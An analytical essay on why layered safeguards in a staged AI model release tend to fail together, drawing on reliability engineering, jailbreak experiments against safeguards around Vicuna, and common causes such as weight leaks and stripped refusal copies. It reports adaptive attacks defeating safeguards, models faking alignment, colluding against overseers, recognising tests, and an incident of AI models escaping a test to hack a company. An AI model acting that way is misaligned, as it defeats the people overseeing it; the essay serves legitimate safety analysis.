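With three safeguards, knowing the correlation between each pair of failures is not enough to calculate the risk that all three fail together. Suppose safeguard A fails when one coin lands heads, B fails when a second coin lands heads, and C fails when the two coins match. Any two of these failures are independent, so multiplying the three failure rates might seem to give the right answer, which would be one in eight. But all three safeguards fail whenever both coins land heads, which happens one time in four. If C instead failed when the coins differed, every pair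 would still be independent, but all three could never fail together.

### The release example with a common cause

Suppose that some dangerous capabilities appear only when the model has specialist software that neither the testers nor the early users own. Suppose also that 5% of dangerous models have such a capability, and that both tests and monitored access always miss it. The overall probability of failure is still 0.1 for tests and 0.2 for monitored access, so this common cause accounts for half of the failures in testing and a quarter of the failures in monitored access.

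Of the 200 dangerous models, the common cause affects 10, and both safeguards miss all 10. Among the other 190, tests miss 10 and monitored access misses 30. If those remaining failures are independent, both safeguards miss about 1.6 of the 190 (10 × 30 / 190). Both therefore miss about 11.6 of the 200 models, a joint failure probability of 0.058 instead of the 0.02 expected if all failures were independent. The correlation between the two safeguards' failures is about 0.32.

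If the weight-level safeguard still fails independently half the time, all three fail with probability 0.029 instead of 0.01.

| Assumption about the failures | Tests and monitored access both fail | All three safeguards fail | Dangerous models released without a working safeguard, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All independent | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Common cause with probability 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 5.8 |
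| As much overlap as possible | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |

The separate failure rates are the same in every row.

Monitored access is still worth having when there is a common cause, because it reduces the share of dangerous models that get through from 10% to 5.8%. But the developer could do better with a less reliable safeguard that the common cause does not affect. An independent safeguard that failed 40% of the time, twice as often as monitored access, would reduce the share to 4%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a technique whose failures have little in common with those of others often deserves more research effort than a more reliable technique that shares their weaknesses.

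The common cause also changes which improvements are worthwhile. If the developer eliminated every test failure that the common cause does not explain, the tests' failure probability would halve, from 0.1 to 0.05. If failures were independent, the joint failure probability would halve too, but with the common cause it would fall only from 0.058 to 0.05. Halving the probability of the common cause instead would lower the joint failure probability to about 0.033, even if the safeguards did not otherwise improve. In this example, buying the specialist software for either group would probably achieve more than repeating the existing tests more carefully.

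### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for half a century. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling common causes to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method in use is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other components in its group. If each component fails with probability p, the common cause has probability βp, and each component fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. The probability that all n components fail is then approximately

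βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The beta factor model assumes that the common cause always disables the whole group, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page from the software company PTC. The manual's version also omits the second term, the chance that all the components fail separately, because it is usually small.

The first term does not depend on n, so the risk cannot fall below it, however large n is. The table uses invented values, with p = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

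| Number of similar safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

The second safeguard reduces the risk by more than four-fifths and the third by about two-fifths, but the fourth makes little difference. No number of similar safeguards can bring the risk below 0.01. A developer can get below that level only by making the common cause rarer or adding a safeguard that the common cause does not affect.

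In the earlier example of testers with unknown skill, two safeguards also failed together with probability 0.0181. A third safeguard helped much more there because even poor testers usually succeed, whereas the beta-factor model assumes that a common cause defeats every attempt. A developer that knew only how often two safeguards failed together could not tell which situation it was in, and might overestimate the benefit of adding a third.

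Engineers estimate beta by judging from failure records which failures had a shared cause. Suppose a company that runs pumps in pairs has recorded 100 pump failures. In 90 of them, one pump failed alone. The other 10 come from five occasions when a single cause disabled both pumps of a pair. Beta is then 10/100, or 0.1. Nuclear risk assessments now mostly use related but more detailed methods. One of these, the alpha-factor model, is based on how often a single event disabled one component, two, three and so on, so it can represent a cause that disables only two of four pumps.

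Published values of beta vary widely. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 report by Bourne, Edwards and colleagues that had some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. We can infer little from these old hardware figures about beta for tests of an AI model, but they do show how much a shared cause can matter even in redundant equipment. The 1981 report considered a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If failures are independent, each component can fail up to 18 times in 1,000 demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, the limit is about 5.

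Littlewood also questions whether beta stays constant as components improve. A fixed beta is correct only if improvements reduce shared faults and other faults in the same proportion. If the shared faults are of a different kind, they may remain while the others disappear, and beta rises. In the release example, the common cause accounts for half of the tests' failures, so their beta is 0.5. If better methods reduced the tests' failure probability from 0.1 to 0.06 without affecting the common cause, beta would rise to 0.83. A developer that kept using 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the probability of a common-cause failure had fallen from 0.05 to 0.03.

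### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Safeguards can also fail together without one event, such as a power cut, disabling them all, because some problems are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the practice of having separate teams write programs to the same specification, hoping they would not all make the same errors. For each possible input, x, they considered what proportion of all the programs that teams might write would fail on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this proportion the difficulty of the input, θ(x).

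Suppose two teams work in complete isolation, so that for any given input, one program's failure has no bearing on the other's. Both then fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The average of θ is the failure probability of a typical program, so the first term is the usual product of two programs' failure probabilities. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so programs from isolated teams will usually have a higher average rate of joint failure than they would if their failures were independent. This happens because one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail.

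Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with five inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, and the other four vary in difficulty. A typical program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about three times in 100,000, but they actually do so about 370 times in 100,000, roughly 110 times as often. A second program helps much less than independence would imply because most of the failures come from two inputs that at least 60% of programs get wrong.

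The same mathematics applies to hardware. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes in which two identical pumps may have to start in more or less stressful conditions. In the worst case, conditions are severe enough one time in ten to make every pump of that type fail, and no pump fails otherwise, so a second pump adds no protection. The release example has a milder common cause, because 5% of dangerous models defeat both safeguards every time and the rest do not.

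Eckhardt and Lee also considered systems in which several programs vote and the majority decides. They took programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 uses and calculated how many a system would need to fail less than once in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but the system needed 17 when difficulty varied. They had no data on how much difficulty varies in practice, so they chose a plausible pattern for illustration.

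Adding programs to a majority vote also makes a wrong result more likely on any input where more than half of all possible programs fail. A developer that commissions several test teams has the same problem if it releases the weights whenever most teams find nothing, because most of them may miss the best-hidden dangers. Stopping the release when any one team finds a serious danger avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

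### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They allowed the teams to use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for the other. If θ is the difficulty for the first method, A, and φ the difficulty for the second, B, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ) × (average of φ) + covariance of θ and φ.

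A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. Both methods are then less likely to fail together than if they failed independently.

In an invented example, two teams test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Of these capabilities, 90% are ordinary and 10% are well hidden. Each team misses 10% of the total.

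| | Ordinary capabilities | Hidden capabilities | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Second team misses, using the same method | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Second team misses, using a different method | 11% | 1% | 10% |
| Both miss, using the same method | 0.25% | 30.25% | 3.25% |
| Both miss, using different methods | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |

If the two teams' mistakes were independent, both would miss the same 1% of the capabilities. They both miss more than 3% when they use the same method, and about 0.5% when they use different methods. Changing its method doesn't make the second team more accurate overall, but most of its mistakes are now on capabilities the first team is good at finding.

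Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application, and suggest that the result may be little more than a mathematical curiosity. A weaker conclusion is easier to defend. If two methods are equally reliable on average, using both should leave less risk than using either one twice, even if the correlation is still positive. By the same reasoning, a developer with five test teams and three equally good methods should spread the teams as evenly as possible, with two on each of two methods and one on the third.

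The methods do have to be comparably good, because a second method that fails on completely different cases can still be the worse choice if it fails often enough. But two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can work better together than the two best methods available. To tell which applies, a developer would need to know in detail where each method fails, and Littlewood and colleagues note that this knowledge is usually missing.

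Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend making each layer of a defence especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. They contrast this with isolating the layers from one another, which can at best make their failures independent. For example, a developer whose testers know little about industrial control systems would gain more from early partners who run power stations than from more partners with the same background as the testers.

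A developer can also lose this kind of variety by accident. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make each program more reliable while making their remaining failures more alike. If a developer uses the same set of known attacks to improve both its tests and its monitoring, both will get better at detecting those attacks, but the attacks they still miss are likely to be ones that neither was improved against.

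### Where the models strain

These models come from fields where similar components fail often enough for engineers to keep useful records, but staged release has no such records. To estimate beta, a developer would need to know how often one cause defeated several of its safeguards, but it may never learn of a missed capability, or may learn of it only after someone misuses the model.

Planting dangerous models for testers and partners to find would help. With 29 planted models, a developer would expect tests and monitored access to both miss 0.6 of them if the failures were independent, and 1.7 with the common cause in the release example. That difference is too small to detect reliably. With 100 models, the expected numbers are 2 and 5.8, and six or more joint failures would happen less than 2% of the time if failures were independent. But researchers can only plant the kinds of danger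 they have thought of, so even a large trial would tend to leave out the causes that are hardest to foresee.

Difficulty is even harder to estimate than beta. It describes all the tests that different teams might have designed, so estimating it directly would require many independently designed tests of the same model. Even then, the result would be an average over possible teams, but a developer needs to know about the particular teams it employed.

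Littlewood and colleagues suggest a coarser calculation that uses information a developer could obtain. The developer divides the cases into classes, multiplies the failure probabilities within each class, and averages the results, weighted by how common each class is. For two teams using the same method in the table above, this gives 3.25%, much closer to the truth than the 1% from multiplying the overall rates. Difficulty probably still varies within each class, so the true figure is likely to be higher still. Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose that regulators treat the result as the lowest failure probability anyone may claim.

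The safeguards in a staged release also differ from one another more than the components these models usually describe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forms its common-cause groups mainly from components that are similar in traits such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and surroundings. A set of biology tests, a two-week hold and a model's refusal training have none of these in common. They have different failure probabilities, so no single beta describes all of them. What counts as failure for a hold is also unclear, because a hold might lead defenders to repair some flaws and not others.

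The correlation identity requires less similarity, but both safeguards must apply to the same case. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that if a filter alters a user's prompt, it changes the input to the next safeguard. In a staged release, the same problem arises if the developer retrains the model after testing, because early users then examine a different model from the one the testers cleared.

Deliberate attack is the most serious difficulty. All the averages above assume that cases arise with fixed frequencies, which is reasonable for pumps but not for people looking for a way past the safeguards. If both teams in the earlier table use the same method, they both miss 3.25% of all dangerous capabilities but 30.25% of the hidden ones. For attackers who concentrate on hidden capabilities after publication, the miss rate is therefore about nine times the average. With the different methods, both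 teams miss 0.55% of each kind, so attackers gain nothing by concentrating on either. Choosing methods with different weaknesses may therefore help more against attackers than the averages suggest.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is still useful for deliberate attacks, because even if an attacker knows exactly what he is doing, the system's owner does not know when somebody will first find a way in. They add that the pattern changes after the first break-in, since intruders may exploit a known weakness intensively until the owner fixes it. The developer of a published model cannot fix it, so an estimate based on the first successful attack would understate the later ones. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini instead model how much effort an adversary needs.

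Littlewood and Strigini also argue that a rough model can show which of two designs is better across a wide range of possible values. In the release example, pairing the tests with an independent safeguard that fails 40% of the time is better than pairing them with monitored access if the probability of the common cause is above about 0.027. A developer choosing between the two only needs to judge whether more than about one dangerous model in 37 would get past both the testers and the early users for the same reason.

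## Experiments that measure whether safeguards fail together

No developer appears to have published a figure for how many dangerous models get past both its testers and its early users. Researchers have measured joint failure in simpler settings, where they could run the same cases through several programs or filters and count those that more than one got wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

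Eckhardt and Lee studied N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on an answer. The usual argument for it assumes that the programs will fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran the finished programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th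 program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs failed together far more often than others. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all the same cases. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Another pair shared 15 failures, compared with 11 expected under independence. An average over all pairs would therefore have given the owner of any two programs very little information about that pair.

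Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are on a line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. The specification was not the cause. Some parts of the task may have been hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Or testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily, leaving the common ones.

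### What the experiment proved

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

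About five years after the original paper, Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that none of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. The most recent one had counted identical faults, but two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, as many of the 27 programs in the original experiment had.

A later experiment led by NASA supports the critics, one of whom took part in the analysis. Four universities produced 20 programs, using a development method close to UCLA's. Across 921,000 test cases, the programs again did not fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports the experiment, explains why the analogy with hardware is doubtful. Hardware parts can wear out independently, but software fails because of faults in its design.

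The critics had a stronger case when they questioned how far the result applies. The experiment used one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers, and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the failures of these programs were not independent, and that predictions based on independence might therefore be too optimistic. Their own figures show that redundancy still helped. An average program failed about 700 times per million cases, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 40 times, or roughly 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the majority vote would have failed only about once per million cases.

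Better testing might not have closed that gap. Knight and Leveson argue that if programmers tend to make a certain mistake, the people who design the tests may make it too. In UCLA's latest study, testers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only two of these were identical. Of the 11 faults found afterwards, two were identical. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that testing removes the unusual mistakes first.

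### Seven safeguards around one language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed asked the same question about AI safeguards. They placed seven around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model:

- a guard model, which is a separate language model that judges whether requests and answers are harmful
- two probes, which read Vicuna's internal signals at different depths
- a filter for improbable text
- a check for odd strings of characters
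- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which gives the model several slightly altered copies of a request and returns a response from the majority

They then took 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately, three times. The attack adapted to each safeguard. With no safeguard in place, it succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3% and the aggregator to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference.

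When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack on Vicuna with no safeguards, the successes in separate runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between safeguards' failures ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 across the 15 possible pairs. Five pairs exceeded the no-safeguard average, but by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind that average differed by up to 0.094. So the experiment gives no evidence that shared weaknesses made any two safeguards fail together more than the attack would have repeated its successes anyway.

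The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of 0.014 to 0.110. These figures are low because the failure rates are unequal. The guard model failed 3% of the time and the text filter 72%, which limits their correlation to a maximum of about 0.11. Their correlation reached that maximum, which means that the filter also failed on every request that got past the guard model.

In those comparisons, each safeguard was tested on prompts written specifically to defeat it. In a deployed system, all the safeguards see the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested each one on the same 800 prompts. The text filter and one of the probes now had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, which would produce that result however differently the two safeguards worked.

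The attack was also run on combinations of safeguards. The first column of figures in the table shows the product of the safeguards' separate failure rates, which is how often all of them would fail together if their failures were independent. The next column counts the requests that defeated every safeguard in the combination when the attack was run on each one alone.

| Safeguards combined | Product of separate rates | Defeated every member separately | Attack on the combination | Best single member |
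|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Text filter and character check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and the added instruction | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Character check and aggregator | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Multiplying the individual failure rates of the six safeguards without the guard model predicts that 14% of attacks would succeed, but 57% did. Stacking the six still helped, since the best one alone let through 65%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member, and adding six safeguards to the guard model brought no measurable gain.

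Counting the requests that defeated both members when each was tested separately gave a closer estimate, but it was still too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Chance could explain much of it, because the attack succeeds on somewhat different requests each time, and a request may count as blocked merely because one run happened to fail. Two runs against the undefended model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. That gap of seven points arises without any safeguards, and the gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points. Whatever the cause, a developer has to test the combination it intends to use.

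All seven safeguards together were also nearly unusable. They refused 83% of one set of harmless requests, compared with 8% for Vicuna alone, and 398 of 400 in another. Here too, testing the safeguards separately was misleading, since only 60% of the requests in the first set were refused by at least one safeguard acting alone.

A different attack changed the ranking of the safeguards. It used about a thirtieth of the search effort and succeeded 22% of the time against undefended Vicuna. The guard model, by far the best safeguard against the first attack, let through 19%. The added instruction, which had no measurable effect on the first attack, let through only 7%. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measure of how safeguards overlap means little unless it is reported with the attack and model used to obtain it.

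The paper's results changed as its method improved. In an earlier version, an attack on the six safeguards without the guard model never succeeded, although the separate results implied a 19% success rate. That version used a single run, and a flaw made some supposedly separate searches repeat each other. In the revision, which fixed the flaw and added repeat runs, the separate results instead underestimated the success rate.

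### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

Two safeguards may miss the same requests because they work in similar ways, so that whatever defeats one also defeats the other, or because some requests easily get past almost any safeguard. The reason doesn't affect the residual risk calculation, since the joint failure rate is the same, but it does affect what the developer should do next. If the safeguards share a mechanism, the developer should replace one with a safeguard that works differently. If certain requests are the problem, a different safeguard may fail on them too, and the developer might do better to change the model.

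Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the difficulty of each request by how often the attack succeeded on it with no safeguards in place. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty was the only thing the safeguards had in common. It predicted an average correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

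The remaining correlation may reflect shared mechanisms, but 100 requests are too few to tell. It was largest between the two probes, at 0.268, which makes sense because both read the same network and were trained on the same examples. However, one of the probes was better at distinguishing two harmless collections of text than at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes may therefore be correlated partly because both are sensitive to topic.

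The earlier version of the paper shows how fragile such findings can be. Among requests of similar difficulty, the odds that one probe failed were 159 times as high when the other had failed. When the researchers graded each response five times and used the majority verdict, the ratio fell to 11.8. After they reset the safeguards' thresholds, they could no longer calculate a meaningful ratio for the probes. The only two safeguards whose failures were still clearly linked were quite different from each other. The researchers withdrew the claim that similar mechanisms had caused the joint failures.

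Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a shared cause of failure. All seven safeguards are applied to the same model, Vicuna, and the difficulty scores come from it too. Suppose a prompt exploits a weakness in Vicuna that also distorts the internal signals the probes read. The adjustment would count this as a difficult case, even though the safeguards failed because they all depend on Vicuna. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the safeguards fixed and vary the model.

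Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, but the results did not settle the question. They had to retrain the probes, and the model refused so readily that the attack succeeded only about 15% of the time without safeguards. Difficulty explained 34% of the average correlation, compared with 71% in the first experiment. The correlation between repeat runs, used as the baseline, ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which was too wide for a useful comparison. After two runs, no pair appeared to exceed the baseline, but the third run overturned that result.

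### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use language models to grade safety tests and filter requests. If models from different companies make the same mistakes, using one to check another adds less protection than it seems. Shared mistakes matter for ordinary software too. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification.

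Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers to test questions were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and that it is also higher between more accurate models. A developer that picks the two best models available as its tester and its filter may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

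*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* mainly measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This helps separate similarity from accuracy, but it doesn't translate directly to safeguards. A filter that labels a dangerous request as safe or unsafe can be wrong only by labeling it safe, so two filters that are both wrong always agree. A developer needs to know how often both are wrong, which this measure leaves out.

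*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.742 to 0.822, with a mean of 0.771. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the correlations about as high. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters with errors this correlated reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds if their errors were independent.

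For comparison, the paper cites other research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Those correlations depend partly on the difficulty of the questions, because when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The high correlations between models are a good reason not to count three models as three independent opinions, but they do not show how much of the overlap comes from similar training.

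Checks of different kinds may have less correlated failures. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied checks on the actions of AI agents and found that the failures of a rule-based check and a language model were closer to independent than those of two language models.

Alotaibi and Ahmed encountered a weakness of model-based testing when the language model they used to judge whether each attack had succeeded declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A model from another developer judged all 240 and classified 167 as successful attacks. Counting the 240 responses as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most safeguards.

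In this case, a second developer's model filled a gap left by the first, but it did not remove every error the two shared. One of the researchers read 618 responses, most of them chosen because they had been difficult to grade, and counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated grading had counted 402. The researcher could also have made mistakes, but if the higher count was right, the models' errors mostly made the safeguards look better than they were.

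### How far the results apply to staged release

The experiments confirm that separately built safeguards can fail together, but they do not provide a correlation that a developer can use in its own calculation. Joint failures were ten times as common as expected among 27 student programs, but that figure is specific to those programs and that task. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise say that their results do not establish the same pattern for frontier models or multi-turn conversations.

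All seven safeguards tested are hosted, so the experiment is mainly relevant to the stages before the weights are published. After publication, the comparable result is the attack's success rate on the undefended models, which was 74% for Vicuna and 15% for Llama-2.

The experiments also test safeguards that make one quick decision about one input. Researchers can put thousands of prompts through a filter in a day. In a staged release, each input is a whole model, and the tests, access tiers and holding period may take weeks or months.

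People also respond to what they learn from one another, whereas the filters in these experiments had fixed rules or thresholds. Early users who read the testers' report might concentrate on areas the testers neglected, which would make joint failure less likely. They might equally look less carefully because the testers reported no problems. A holding period also depends on what maintainers and users outside the company do, which has no equivalent in an experiment on filters.

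No published experiment appears to have measured joint failure across a whole staged release. Simpler measurements are also rare. Yang found only one earlier study, by Alotaibi and Ahmed, of correlated failure within a set of AI defences.

A developer could still borrow their method of comparing repeat runs. It could have one team twice test a set of models with planted dangerous capabilities, the second time without access to its first results, and count the models the team misses both times. It could then give the same models to a team that uses another method. If the two teams' misses overlap as much as the first team's own misses did, the developer has no evidence that the new method adds variety. Without the repeat test, the developer might attribute the overlap to similar methods when some of the models are just hard to assess.

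This would work only if the teams missed a fair number of models. When the guard model let through just 3% of attacks, there were too few failures for its correlations to be informative, and this problem gets worse as safeguards improve. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates, and they thought the other arguments for independence were too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

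## Shared causes of failure in a staged release

A developer that cannot measure how often its safeguards fail together can still look for reasons they might. Dung and Mai did this for alignment techniques, which are ways of training or designing an AI system to do what people intend.

### Comparing techniques by what defeats them

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some conditions threaten only one family of techniques. AI debate, for example, has two systems argue in front of a human judge, and it fails if falsehoods are as easy to defend as truths. The paper concentrates on seven conditions that could defeat techniques with little in common:

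- Developers cannot or will not pay the technique's "safety tax", meaning its cost in money or performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake agreement with their developers' aims.
- AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
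- Models behave well in training but dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

For each of seven techniques, Dung and Mai then judged which of these conditions would defeat it.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
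| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| AI debate | Two systems argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust concepts such as honesty inside the model | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems | 2 | 0 |

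The two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation take the fewest resources to adopt. They share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three adds less protection than it seems to. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those conditions but take far more resources. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since only dangerous behaviour in unfamiliar situations clearly defeats both. That condition also defeats every other technique except Scientist AI.

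These are the two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory and uncertain. The count for iterated amplification may be too low, because they say in their discussion that deception and collusion could affect it too. The method also gives every condition the same weight, though two techniques that share five unlikely conditions may fail together less often than two that share one likely condition.

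### Applying the method to release safeguards

Dung and Mai left out safety evaluations and monitoring, which make up much of a staged release. They also focused mainly on AI systems that cause harm by pursuing the wrong aims, whereas a developer publishing weights worries mostly about misuse. They recommend keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change. A developer can do that with a hosted model but cannot add a reserve safeguard to copies people have already downloaded.

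A developer can still list the conditions that might defeat its safeguards and check each safeguard against each condition. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for AI guardrails, warns that layers fail together when they share training data, base models, categories of forbidden content or infrastructure. In a staged release, safeguards may also depend on the same people and decisions.

| Common cause | Safeguards it can defeat | Evidence |
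|---|---|---|
| The weights leave the developer's control | All hosted safeguards, and the holding period if this happens early | Documented leaks, but no confirmed theft by December 2025 |
| Somebody shares a copy without safeguards | Refusal training, for every user at once | Altered copies circulate, but nobody has measured the harm |
| Capability rises after release | Tests, and any tier or hold based on them | A documented gain from retraining an existing base model |
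| Testers use weak elicitation | Internal and external tests, and any tier or hold based on them | Experiments |
| The model recognises tests | Several tests at once | Recognition is well measured, but its effects are disputed |
| Competition rewards speed | Testing and holding periods | Mostly argument |

### Leaks and theft

Once the weights leave the developer's control, every hosted safeguard stops working at the same time. The developer chooses when this happens in a planned publication, but a leak may come before testers have finished or defenders have repaired anything, as when LLaMA's weights leaked a week after Meta announced the model.

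Theft could do more damage because a thief might take a model that the developer had decided never to publish, and might keep the theft secret, so defenders would not know to prepare. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that make companies careful. The researchers knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

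The reason to worry about theft is therefore weak security. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Companies that store other developers' models are also exposed. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached internal data sets and company credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. The attack was not a theft of weights, but Hugging Face hosts a great many of them.

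An example with invented numbers shows why more filters would help little. Suppose that one misuse attempt in 1,000 gets past all of a developer's hosted safeguards, and that the weights have a 2% chance of leaking on the first day of a holding period. An attempt during the hold would succeed about 2.1% of the time. A perfect extra filter would lower this only to 2%, while halving the chance of a leak would lower it to about 1.1%.

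The remedy is to protect stored weights better. Bengio and colleagues think that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated, but that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Companies also lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, better security protects them only until publication.

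### One stripped copy for many users

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts possible misusers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the original developer's. A public release gives all four groups access to the weights on the same day.

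Refusal training can fail for all users at once, because only one person or team has to remove it. If a professional team strips out the refusals and uploads the modified model, ordinary users can download it, and their inability to remove the refusals themselves no longer protects anyone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people want harmful help from a model and 50 of them know how to remove its refusals. If everyone had to remove the refusals themselves, refusal training would stop the other 9,950. Once one of the 50 shares a modified copy, refusal training stops only those who cannot find or run that copy. A developer that estimated the failure probability from individual users' skill would get 0.5%, but the eventual figure could be close to 100%.

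There is no reliable count of the harm altered copies have caused. According to the framework, the largest models need so much computing power that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This offers some protection, but one operator with enough hardware could sell many customers access to a model stripped of its safeguards.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tools to trace harmful models to their origin, because prevention alone is not reliable once weights are public.

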